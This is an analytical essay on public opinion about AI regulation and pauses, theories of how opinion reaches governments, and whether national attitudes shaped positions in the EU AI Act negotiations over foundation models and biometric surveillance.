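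A person can say AI is developing "too fast" without wanting the government to do anything. A CBS News poll comes closer to measuring support for a policy. *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it.

Democrats and Republicans differ more over the speed of AI development than over its safety. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But in *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety first. Many Republicans apparently want AI to be safe but don't want to slow its development.

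Comparable questions from other countries are scarce. According to its title, the CeSIA survey of French opinion found that only 8% want to speed AI up, the same share that answered "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll. The two questions differ, but few people in either country want AI to go faster.

In Britain the main evidence points the other way. Greenberg, in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*, quotes Elena Simperl, director of the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in London, who said of the institution's own survey that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better. The survey was about the economy. Six in ten Britons expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, half expected its effects to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. People that anxious might well support a slowdown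 if a pollster asked, so Simperl's remark is an interpretation, not a measurement. It does fit the experiment, where the British had the largest safety gap.

### A temporary stop

A YouGov poll of 2,161 eligible voters in Germany, taken between 11 and 14 September, found that 64% favoured temporarily halting the development of especially powerful AI systems if experts seriously doubted that the risks could be adequately controlled. Another 20% were against and 17% didn't know, according to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report by the Protestant news agency epd.

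The interviews began three days after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI, and around the same time the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development. Germans were therefore answering at the height of the news coverage, and the question they were asked mentioned expert doubt.

In Politico's poll that same week, 48% of Americans wanted a pause, 16 points below the German figure, although Americans were more likely than Germans to see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. If fear drove support for a pause and the two questions were equivalent, support should have been higher among Americans.

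The most likely reason they did not is the condition in the German question. It asks people to suppose that experts have serious doubts, which gives them both an expert opinion to follow and a reason to stop. Someone who thinks AI is probably under control can still agree. A question about a pause without that condition leaves people to decide for themselves whether the danger is serious. Some of the gap may still be a real difference between the countries, since the German preference for safety was also stronger in the December 2025 experiment, but we can't tell how much from the two polls.

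German support for a pause varied little by party, from 72% among Green voters and 70% among Social Democrats to 63% among Christian Democrats and 61% among AfD voters. American Democrats and Republicans differed more, by about 25 points, on whether AI is moving too fast. German men were more likely than women to oppose a pause (24% against 16%), which matches the survey Dessewffy describes, where men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries. Older Germans tended to be more in favour of a pause, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over.

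News reports blur the difference between stopping and slowing. The epd article has "pause" in its headline, but its summary describes support for a "Verlangsamung" (slowdown). A reader who saw only the summary would think Germans had been asked the same question CBS asked Americans.

### A ban on superintelligence

The strongest restriction pollsters have tested is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Campaign groups paid for the best-known polls. The Future of Life Institute, which wants limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In January 2025 the British group ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60% of Britons favoured outlawing AI smarter than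 humans.

Both are majorities, and the American 64% is larger than the 48% who wanted a pause a year later, so a harsher measure seems to have had more support than a milder one. The wording explains at least part of this. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe, and the second position resembles the conditional stop in the German poll. The subject also differs, since a pause could delay the next version of a chatbot people already use, while a ban on superintelligence would take away nothing they have. Dessewffy's conclusion that Europeans want rules and not bans is compatible with these results because it concerns AI in general and the tools people rely on now.

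The experiment is the closest available evidence for Asia, Africa and Latin America. Public support for safety-first rules was weak in India and China, so a ban probably wouldn't be much more popular there, but the British and American figures can't be used to test this.

### Rivals and costs

American opponents of strict rules usually argue that China would overtake the United States. Polls that mention this argument get very different answers depending on what they ask about it. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, found that 69% of registered voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, potentially threatening America's long-term global security. The same share would be concerned if adversaries such as China were winning the race. In the first question, respondents were told of the threat and asked only whether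 it concerned them, so they could agree without accepting any trade-off, and a person can worry about China while wanting strict rules at home.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter regulation against the chance of ceding the lead to China. A majority preferred stricter regulation. The AP-NORC poll instead asked people to rate several goals separately. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, with Republicans more likely to say so than Democrats.

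These results are less contradictory than they look. If TechNet's sample and AP-NORC's were alike, at least 49% of Americans would both worry about falling behind and want human control made a high priority. Most of those people appear to put control first when the two conflict. The polls can't show how many voters would change their answer if a question mentioned China. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, mentioning China to only one half.

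The German pause question, as epd reports it, did not mention China or the downsides of stopping. Support might have been lower if pollsters had asked about a pause that other countries ignored, and higher if they had assured respondents that everyone would stop.

Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey described different outcomes of using AI in a workplace and asked how strictly the government should regulate it. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing the firm any extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Voters across the political spectrum responded this way, and those of radical-right parties were as sensitive to the outcomes as anyone else.

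Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people on the left wanted stricter workplace rules than people on the right. Lundgren and Tallberg did not find this difference, but they asked who should write the rules and for what purpose, while Sacchi and Buzzelli asked how strict the rules should be. The countries also differed. Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed 11 rich democracies, where left and right often disagree over jobs and profits. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries included China and India, where a left-right scale built from questions about income equality and public ownership may not sort people in the same way.

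## How can public opinion affect a government's negotiating position?

Few voters know what their ministers are negotiating in Brussels or at an international summit, so if public opinion affects a government's position, it usually does so indirectly, through politicians' guesses about the next election or through people who show them polls. A government is responsive if opinion changed its position. It can agree with its voters without being responsive, because it might have taken the same position anyway.

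### Routes from voters to ministers

Public opinion affects a government's negotiating position most directly through the government's fear of losing votes. Governments try to anticipate what voters will reward, so they can respond before anyone complains. Wratil's *Governing Europe for the people* found that on left-right issues governments follow the public most closely near national elections. Franchino, Kayser and Wratil's *Electoral competitiveness and responsiveness* (2022) found that governing parties also adjust when they risk losing their place in the party system, but not when an early election becomes more likely. Two governments whose publics hold the same views may therefore behave differently if only one of them is in electoral danger.

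Coalition partners and parliaments can also convey voters' views to a minister. *Enforcing the Compromise* examined 1,694 positions that ministers from 22 countries took in the EU Council. It reports that ministers represented the coalition's compromise rather than their own position where cabinet rules and parliamentary oversight made it easy for partners to challenge them. A small party whose voters care about an issue can therefore influence a negotiation led by another party's minister. Governments also use the Council's voting records to send signals to their national parliaments, according to *Governments’ legislative behaviour in the EU Council*.

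Unelected officials have reasons to follow public opinion too. The Loop's *The European Commission is no longer technocratic* reports, based on statistical analysis and interviews, that the Commission's priorities track the issues the public considers important, such as crime and migration. Officials also cite public consultations. This can mean that a consultation shaped a proposal, or that officials found support for something they already wanted.

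Campaign groups and lobbyists commission polls to persuade politicians that voters agree with them. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have used polls to argue for limits on superintelligence, and TechNet has used them to stress competition with China. Even polls that measure opinion badly can influence a government if ministers believe them.

### What can outweigh voters

Business usually has the advantage when voters aren't watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers, which are acquisitions that a company's managers oppose, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can cost many people their jobs, but the public rarely paid attention to the rules, so parties and legislatures left them largely to organised managers. The managers won through lobbying skill and legislators' deference to their expertise, more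 than through campaign donations. In the Netherlands, managers dominated a committee on takeover rules. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book's argument, the committee served their main aim of keeping their companies' defences against takeovers, although it might look like a failure.

This advantage depends on low salience, meaning that the issue matters less to voters than most others. Culpepper's contrasting case is executive pay, which angers voters and puts politicians under pressure. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) adds that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention, which they do mainly through the media. Corporate scandals can produce that attention. According to Karpf's *Book review*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash* that scandals can turn existing opinions into pressure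 on political leaders, especially when the scandal doesn't fit party lines.

Voters have a better chance of prevailing over business on issues they care strongly about, but they don't always win. Swiss companies were united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay and lost both votes. They defeated an initiative on inheritance tax after persuading much of the press that the tax would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Ministers are therefore likely to worry about public opinion on AI only if voters rank its risks among their main concerns, rather than just agreeing in a poll that the risks exist.

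Firms that are vital to a national economy can keep their influence even when politics becomes heated. Ireland's economy depends on American technology companies, and those companies depend on Irish governments to fight for their interests in EU negotiations. Culpepper notes that this bargain has survived decades of political upheaval. In Hungary, popular anger hurt foreign banks, which the government could do without. Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on them while keeping its bargains with German carmakers.

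Ministries and allies also influence a government's position. An economics ministry probably hears more from industry than a justice ministry does, so the choice of lead ministry can affect a country's position before ministers consider any polling. A government might also sign a declaration to please an ally, or refuse to sign because its ally refused. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil note in *Government responsiveness in the European Union* (2016) that most research on governments in international organisations explains their behaviour by geopolitics, economic and military resources, and special interests.

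Public opinion and policy can match even when opinion did not shape policy. For example, a large AI industry may make a country's people more hopeful about AI and also lead its government to oppose strict rules.

### When governments in the Council follow voters

Hagemann and colleagues tested whether governments respond to public opinion when they vote in the Council of the EU, using votes from January 1999 to October 2011. They counted both "no" votes and abstentions as opposition. They measured opinion with a Eurobarometer question on whether EU membership was a good thing, a bad thing or neither. They scored these answers 1, −1 and 0 and averaged them for each country.

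The researchers matched each vote to public opinion six months earlier, so that opinion came first. They gave each country its own baseline, so the estimate comes from changes within countries rather than lasting differences between them, such as Britain always being more sceptical than Ireland. They also controlled for unemployment, inflation, each country's net receipts from the EU budget, and the views of the parties in power.

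Governments opposed EU laws more often when their publics had become more sceptical of the EU. The pattern appeared on laws that extended EU authority, for example on migration and the environment, but not on agriculture, fisheries or the internal market. The result barely changed after accounting for the governing parties' views, so it doesn't simply reflect voters replacing pro-EU governments with sceptical ones. The effect was larger when national parties had recently given European integration more space in their manifestos.

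The effect is small in absolute terms. Governments opposed only 1.33% of the measures in the sample, or about 13 in every 1,000 votes. Even when parties were paying more attention to integration, a typical change in opinion added or removed only one to three opposing votes per 1,000. Hagemann and colleagues call this substantial because opposition is so rare, and the change is roughly 8% to 23% of the baseline.

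The opposing votes didn't change the laws either, because every act that reached a vote passed. Hagemann and colleagues use the term "signal responsiveness" for a government voting against a law to show voters at home that it shares their doubts. The newspapers they examined ran an average of 0.4 articles about a law when none of seven selected governments opposed it, and 1.4 when three did. Opposition may attract coverage, or controversial laws may attract more of both.

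One example shows how hard it is to identify a government's motive. In September 2011, Spain voted against a directive raising motorway tolls for heavy vehicles, and the Spanish press reported the vote widely. The Spanish public was unusually critical of the EU at the time, which fits the theory that governments oppose EU laws to please sceptical voters. But Spain said it objected because the tolls would raise trade costs for countries on the EU's edge, and the vote would also have pleased haulage companies.

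Support for EU membership is only a rough guide to opinion on a particular law, since a person can support membership and oppose the law. Later research uses other measures of opinion and examines other stages of negotiation. Wratil's thesis, *Modes of government responsiveness in the European Union* (2018), studied the positions that governments took in Council negotiations. Left-right issues matter more consistently in national elections than European integration does, so Wratil expected governments to follow opinion on them more systematically. The thesis supports this and finds that governments' responsiveness on integration depends on how salient it is.

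*When the EU Council responds to public opinion* (Yordanova, Ershova and colleagues, 2025) matched the Council's positions on expanding EU authority to public support for EU action in 21 policy areas between 2009 and 2019. It found evidence that the Council responds to opinion across member states. The study is closer to a test of policy-specific opinion, but it covers the Council's collective position, so it can't show which governments changed their positions.

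Other studies, including some on immigration, where voters would be expected to matter, have found no link between domestic opinion and governments' positions. Overall, the evidence supports the view that opinion affects positions only under some conditions, and that the effect is easiest to detect when an issue is prominent in domestic politics. It does not support a firm prediction for the AI Act, because the Act rests mainly on internal-market powers but also extends EU authority to a new field. Hagemann and colleagues found no effect for internal-market issues.

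### When policy changes opinion

A government's decision can also change what the public tells pollsters afterwards. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. If P\* is the level of policy people prefer and P is the level they have, their demand for more is

R = P\* − P

Public demand for more of a policy rises when people's preferred level of it rises, and falls when the government provides more of it. Wlezien tested this with American opinion on spending for defence and five social areas between 1977 and 1991. Each year, surveys asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. Support for more spending fell after Congress increased appropriations and rose after it cut them.

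Polls that ask whether regulation should go further are hard to compare between countries because the answers depend on the rules each country already has. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of strictness, people in one country want rules at level 8 and already have them, while people in another want level 5 and have level 2. The polls would find more demand for stricter rules in the second country, even though its people want weaker rules than people in the first. The strictness of regulation would then appear unrelated to public opinion, or even opposed to it. Questions about a specific measure avoid part of this problem.

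The thermostat model works only if people have some idea of what the government is doing. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that Americans mostly infer this from which party holds the White House. They conclude that the model applies where the parties regularly take opposite sides, and shouldn't apply to issues on which they generally agree, such as the space programme. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien give the news a larger role, explaining in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that press and television coverage gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading. *Immigration as a thermostat?* extends the model beyond American budgets, describing a similar movement between immigration policy and opinion in Western Europe from 1980 to 2017.

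AI may not yet meet these conditions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology didn't predict support for regulating AI across their seven countries, which suggests that most people learn little about AI policy from party labels. And if many Europeans haven't noticed the AI Act, it will have done little to reduce their demand for rules.

Public support can lead to a policy, but adopting a policy can also increase support for it. *The responsive public* (Mikulaschek, 2023) tested this effect for EU policies, using survey experiments and a survey that was already under way when the European Council, the body of EU leaders, endorsed a policy. Comparing people interviewed before and after the decision showed that support surged immediately afterward, but only among people who trust the EU. The paper also reports that unanimous decisions are a stronger cue to the public than decisions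 with vocal dissent.

The theory of elite cues explains why this happens. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people take many of their political views from leaders and the media instead of working through each issue themselves. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that cues work better when an issue is complex, when people know little about it, and when the source seems to share their beliefs. AI regulation is complex and unfamiliar to most people, so public opinion about it should be fairly easy to influence.

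There is less direct evidence on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to back four kinds of moderation of AI systems, which matches what their parties' leaders say. Supporters may be taking cues from those leaders, but people also choose parties that already agree with them.

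Once a law is in place, people may approve of it because leaders they trust passed it (elite cues), and they may also feel less need for another (the thermostat effect). Either effect makes a poll taken afterwards poor evidence of what made the government act.

### A test for real cases

A claim that opinion shaped a government's position on AI should meet four conditions:

1. Timing: someone measured the relevant opinion before the government took its position.
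2. Pattern: governments with different publics took correspondingly different positions.
3. Trace: documents, speeches or interviews show that opinion entered the decision.
4. Rivals: other explanations, such as industry, ideology or alliances, account for the positions less well.

Comparing when public opinion formed with when the government chose its position rules out cases in which the government or its allies had already shaped opinion. This requires the date of the decision, not just of the final vote, since a ministry may settle its position months earlier. The opinion must also concern the policy being negotiated. A poll on AI and jobs is weak evidence about why a government wanted duties on frontier developers.

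When only a few countries are compared, public opinion and policy can easily line up by chance. If the two were unrelated, ranking countries by opinion would still give the same order as ranking them by policy half the time with two countries, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four. Governments also influence each other, so a position shared by a group of allies may reflect a single decision.

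The strongest evidence that public opinion changed a government's negotiating position is internal papers in which officials attribute the change to voters. A minister's speech citing a poll is weaker evidence, because ministers look for polls that support what they have already decided. A lack of evidence doesn't prove that opinion had no effect, since governments rarely publish their deliberations and few ministers like to admit that they are following polls. But without evidence, one can claim only that opinion and policy matched.

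By this standard, Hagemann and colleagues' research provides good evidence on timing, on pattern and against the rival explanations it could measure, but it finds little trace of public opinion in how ministers made their decisions. Press coverage shows that voters could have noticed the opposing votes, but not that ministers cast them with voters in mind.

Policy can match public opinion without being influenced by it, as an invented example shows. In March, a survey finds that 65% of people in Norland and 35% in Sudmark want strict limits on delivery drones. In October, Norland's government votes for strict limits and Sudmark's votes against them. The timing and pattern are consistent with public opinion influencing the votes. Then both governments release their papers. Norland's officials had argued that the country's largest drone maker already met the proposed standard and its foreign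 competitors didn't. Sudmark's officials had passed on an objection from a delivery company that would have had to replace its fleet. No memo, speech or interview mentions the survey or voters. The record therefore contains no trace of public opinion affecting either decision, and the two companies' interests are enough to explain both votes.

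## Did public attitudes shape national positions on the EU AI Act?

Most Europeans wanted rules for AI before the EU agreed on any, and support was high in countries on both sides of the dispute that nearly stopped the law from passing. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Yet the French were less enthusiastic about AI than most other Europeans, and Germans were among the strongest supporters of AI laws. The record contains many signs that companies and coalition partners influenced these governments, but almost none that voters did.

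### What Europeans thought before the deal

Europeans mostly welcomed AI when the EU began to consider rules for it. In March 2017 Eurobarometer interviewed nearly 30,000 people in person, and 68% thought robots and AI were good for society, according to Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans*. In November 2019, 51% wanted public policy to ensure that AI was ethical, according to the European Commission. In a separate round that December, 80% of 27,498 people thought digital services and apps that use AI should tell their users.

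Consumer groups surveyed people in nine countries in the same weeks, hoping to influence the law. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, found that fewer than 20% thought existing rules could protect them from the harm AI might do. About 56% had low trust in the authorities to control it. In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 66% agreed that AI "can be hazardous and should be banned by authorities". The statement joins two claims, and many people who agreed probably wanted a ban only on hazardous systems. Respondents in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden could also answer "no opinion", so their results aren't comparable with those of the other four countries. This rules out comparing France or Germany with Italy.

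From February to June 2020 the European Commission consulted the public on its AI white paper, a document setting out policy options. *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (2025), Haziyev's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, reports more than 1,200 replies and widespread support for regulatory oversight. Because governments, companies, campaign groups and academics could all reply, the consultation recorded what interested parties wanted and can't be used to compare public attitudes between countries.

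The best comparison between member states comes from June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 4,006 people from online panels, about 500 in each of eight countries. Overall, 63% approved of AI. Approval was almost 80% in Romania and Spain but below 50% in France. Asked what would increase their trust in AI, 76% said it was important for a national authority to introduce laws guaranteeing ethical standards. Romanians (90%) and Germans (82%) were the most likely to say so. Because the national samples were equal in size, the other six countries must have averaged about 73%.

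Only 30% of respondents had heard of the proposed AI Act. The share among Europeans generally was probably lower, because 40% of the sample had a university degree, a higher proportion than in the general population. National governments were the second least trusted of the bodies that might ensure a beneficial use of AI, which means many respondents wanted laws from institutions they didn't much trust.

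Worldwide surveys asked broader questions. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked in 2019 and 2021 whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Ipsos asked in 2022 and 2023 whether AI products made people nervous, and nervousness was sharply higher in the second survey, which followed ChatGPT's release. These questions measure general worry about AI and don't cover duties for the companies that develop models.

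Later surveys can't explain what governments did in 2023. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) found that Europeans still had a generally positive view of recent digital technologies, though less positive than seven years earlier, but its interviews took place in April and May 2024, after the negotiations had ended.

### From the proposal to the Parliament's position

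The Commission decided to legislate before most of this evidence existed. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, as a candidate for Commission president, four months before the Eurobarometer round that found 51% in favour of public action. The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis, notes that the draft adapted its system for checking AI products from existing EU product safety law.

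The Act does meet one popular demand by requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines. In the Eurobarometer survey, 80% of respondents wanted services to disclose their use of AI. But the Commission's expert group had recommended such disclosure in its ethics guidelines of April 2019, eight months before Eurobarometer asked. The Act didn't add a general right to refuse automated decisions, although in BEUC's survey 77% of people in one group of countries and 66% in the other thought users should have one. EU data protection law already gives a limited right of this kind.

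Governments adopted their common position in the Council unanimously in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the Council adopted its position. The Council's text already covered general-purpose AI, because the French government had added rules for it while chairing the Council in the first half of 2022, under a presidency that rotates among member states every six months. But the text left most of the detail for later. By the time the Parliament voted, ChatGPT had been in the news for more than six months, and members added an article imposing duties on developers of foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

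The three institutions then had to merge their texts. In autumn 2023 the Spanish presidency and the Parliament favoured a tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German website on constitutional law, developers of those models would have had to let testers try to defeat their safeguards before release and accept outside audits afterwards.

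This plan broke down at a technical meeting on 10 November, when several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the presidency to withdraw it. The Parliament's negotiators walked out together because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate for the Council, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, said afterwards that when he left the room, he would have put the law's chances at 10% at most, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

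### The French, German and Italian paper

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper (an informal document that sets out a position without formally committing anyone). They welcomed the Act as a whole but objected to regulating models, because they thought the risks came from how people used AI and not from the technology. Under this approach, a bank that used a foundation model to score loan applicants would have legal duties, while the model's developer would have almost none.

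In place of legal duties for developers the paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would work as follows:

1. Each developer would publish a model card for every foundation model, describing its capabilities, limits and intended use, with details such as the number of parameters and the results of bias studies and security tests.
2. An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check that developers applied the model cards.
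3. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.
4. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and didn't correct the problem, the EU could create a system of sanctions after studying the failures and assessing the impact.

The paper made only the model card mandatory. A developer could comply by publishing an accurate card for a dangerous model, since the paper didn't require anyone to reduce the risks that the card revealed.

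The governments also opposed having two tiers of rules. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, explains their reasoning. Rules that bound only the largest providers, which were mostly American, would seem to favour smaller European providers, but customers might then trust the European firms less and go elsewhere. This concern about customers' trust is the closest the three governments came to an argument from public attitudes.

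The argument for the paper was that nobody yet knew which rules for foundation models would work, so detailed duties might hold back European newcomers without making anyone safer. Members of the Parliament thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the burden of regulation to smaller companies, according to Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv. Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which the Parliament was already asking for. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that one Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

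The French government had an interest in protecting Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old that was developing models to compete with OpenAI's. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the company's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder and close ally of President Emmanuel Macron who had been digital minister until the previous year. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that Macron publicly pressed for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral.

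The German firm Aleph Alpha had received money from SAP and Bosch, two of the country's best-known companies, and Meyer described the German government as its enthusiastic champion. European industry more broadly also lobbied hard against regulating foundation models. The creative industries lobbied for regulation, mainly because they wanted developers to disclose their training material.

Both German ministries responsible for the Act backed the paper. Volker Wissing of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) ran the digital ministry and Robert Habeck of the Greens ran the economy ministry, in a coalition led by the Social Democrats. Wissing told Reuters that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself if Germany wanted a place "in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, said the proposal balanced opportunities against risks.

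Experts who opposed the paper wrote to the German government on 28 November to try to change its mind, and the next day Amnesty International urged all three governments not to undermine the Act. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports that Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy. This pressure came from organisations and specialists. It may have reflected wider public feeling, but ministers had no mass protests or election results to react to.

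### Could three governments have blocked the law?

Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%. If all three had voted against the Act and every other country had voted for it, the countries in favor would have represented only 53% of the EU's population, short of the 65% threshold.

The Act would still have passed, because a blocking minority needs at least four states. Any fourth state joining the three would have been enough to block it, even Malta, which has about 0.1% of the EU's people.

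The position changed quickly when any of the three dropped out:

| Governments opposed | Share of EU population | Extra support needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 47% | One state of any size |
| Germany and France | 34% | Two states with a little over 1% between them |
| France and Italy | 28% | Two states with about 7% between them |
| France alone | 15% | Three states with about 20% between them |

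France, Germany and Italy could cause so much trouble without a blocking minority because, as Hagemann and colleagues found, governments rarely settle disputes in the Council by voting against each other. A presidency is reluctant to outvote the EU's three largest economies, and they had a good chance of finding a fourth government among the other 24 to form a blocking minority. Time was also short because the June 2024 European elections would bring a new Parliament and Commission, and a long delay might have killed the law without any vote.

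### How the dispute ended

In late November, the Commission offered a compromise that dropped the term "foundation models" and required developers of especially powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Negotiators made no progress at a technical meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

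The last trilogue began on 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose models. They took a recess, then settled police use of AI in a second long session that ended late on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and developers of models that posed a systemic risk would have further ones. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding, tiered rules of this kind three weeks earlier, while the Parliament had wanted stronger ones.

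France, Germany and Italy were unenthusiastic about the deal, and member states tried to influence the wording of the preamble while officials finalised the text. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January 2024, refused to reopen the main provisions and told governments to accept or reject the text. France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opponents to win concessions.

The French effort failed in the last days of January, when Germany decided to support the Act. Bertuzzi reports that Wissing had become isolated from his coalition partners and had to give up his reservations. According to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, Wissing's spokesman said the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. This is a small concession compared with the November demands, and it does not concern foundation models.

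Italy then decided not to resist. It had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it preferred to avoid a public dispute. In France, the Economy Ministry still disliked the text, but the Culture Ministry wanted protection for copyright holders, and the Interior Ministry was happy with the exceptions for police. France finally agreed "with strict conditions", including a review of the threshold for systemic risk and protection for trade secrets.

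The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the Act on 2 February 2024. Habeck's ministry, which had opposed statutory duties for model developers in its November paper, welcomed the vote (BMWK, 2024). Ministers unanimously gave final approval that May. The EU has since reopened parts of the law.

### Biometric surveillance

Police use of biometric identification divided the institutions as much as foundation models did. The technology compares people's faces or other physical traits with a database, and its "real-time" form can search for a wanted person among people walking past a camera. The Commission had proposed to ban real-time police use in public places, with some exceptions. The Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions, while governments wanted wider ones. In the final hours of negotiations, there was still "strong disagreement" over law enforcement, according to IAPP's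 *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

The governments largely won. The Act bans real-time biometric identification by police in public places but allows it for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

Individual governments' positions on biometric recognition are harder to establish than their positions on foundation models. Austria wanted stricter limits and attached a statement to the February vote raising concerns about the police exceptions and remote identification. France leaned towards looser limits. Its parliament had authorised AI analysis of camera footage for the 2024 Olympics, although without facial recognition, and the Interior Ministry's satisfaction with the exceptions helped persuade the French government to support the Act. Germany's governing parties had promised in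 their 2021 coalition agreement to seek an EU ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. Germany still voted for an Act that allows it in some cases, so that public promise did not decide its final position.

The public was probably closer to the governments than to the Parliament on this issue. In the June 2021 survey, law enforcement and the environment were the two areas where people most approved of using AI, at 67% on average. The question did not mention cameras or faces, and approval might have been lower if it had. But BEUC found that 57% of respondents in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain agreed that governments were using AI to control citizens, as did 44% in the other five countries. After the deal, Davies (2024), in *Europeans don't trust AI when it comes to elections*, reported that people surveyed in ten European countries trusted the police and the military to use AI for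 surveillance.

Most people seem to have favoured both AI laws and the use of AI in policing. The Parliament was closer to public opinion on AI laws, but governments were closer on policing. If members of the Parliament had simply followed opinion, they would have had little reason to insist on a complete ban on live facial recognition. The idea that the Parliament spoke for the public while governments spoke for special interests is therefore too simple.

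### Did the warier publics have the stricter governments?

A claim that opinion shaped these positions has to pass the tests of timing, pattern, trace and rival explanations. General support for AI laws passes the timing test because pollsters had measured it by 2021. Opinion on foundation models fails it because the surveys that allow a comparison between member states are older than the term, which Stanford University researchers introduced in August 2021.

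If national opinion had driven the dispute, we would expect people to be keenest on AI, or least interested in regulation, in the countries whose governments wanted the lightest rules. The table compares those three countries with Spain, which proposed binding tiers, and Romania, which did not sign the paper.

| Country | Approved of AI, June 2021 | Thought national AI laws important, June 2021 | Government's position on foundation models, November 2023 |
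|---|---|---|---|
| France | Under 50% | No more than 82% | Led the opposition to binding rules |
| Germany | Under 80% | 82% | Joined the opposition |
| Italy | Under 80% | No more than 82% | Joined the opposition |
| Spain | Almost 80% | No more than 82% | Proposed binding rules in two tiers |
| Romania | Almost 80% | 90% | Did not join the opposition |

The French public was warier of AI than the Spanish public, but the French government wanted lighter rules, the opposite of what would be expected if public attitudes had shaped national positions. Approval was about 30 points lower in France, far beyond the margin of error of about six points for a difference between samples of this size. Germans were more likely than people in most of the other countries surveyed to call AI laws important, but their government opposed a law for the most powerful models.

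There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Spain was chairing the Council and had to find a text that the Parliament would accept, so its proposal may not reflect what its own government wanted. Meyer mentions other EU countries that favoured rules for foundation models but doesn't name them, so it is unclear which countries were on the stricter side. The German position was also less at odds with German opinion than it seems, because the November paper supported the rest of the Act and was therefore compatible with wanting a law on AI in hiring or lending.

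In BEUC's survey, 57% of respondents in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain had low trust in the authorities to control AI, compared with 56% in the group that included France and Germany. Governments therefore had no large national difference in trust to respond to.

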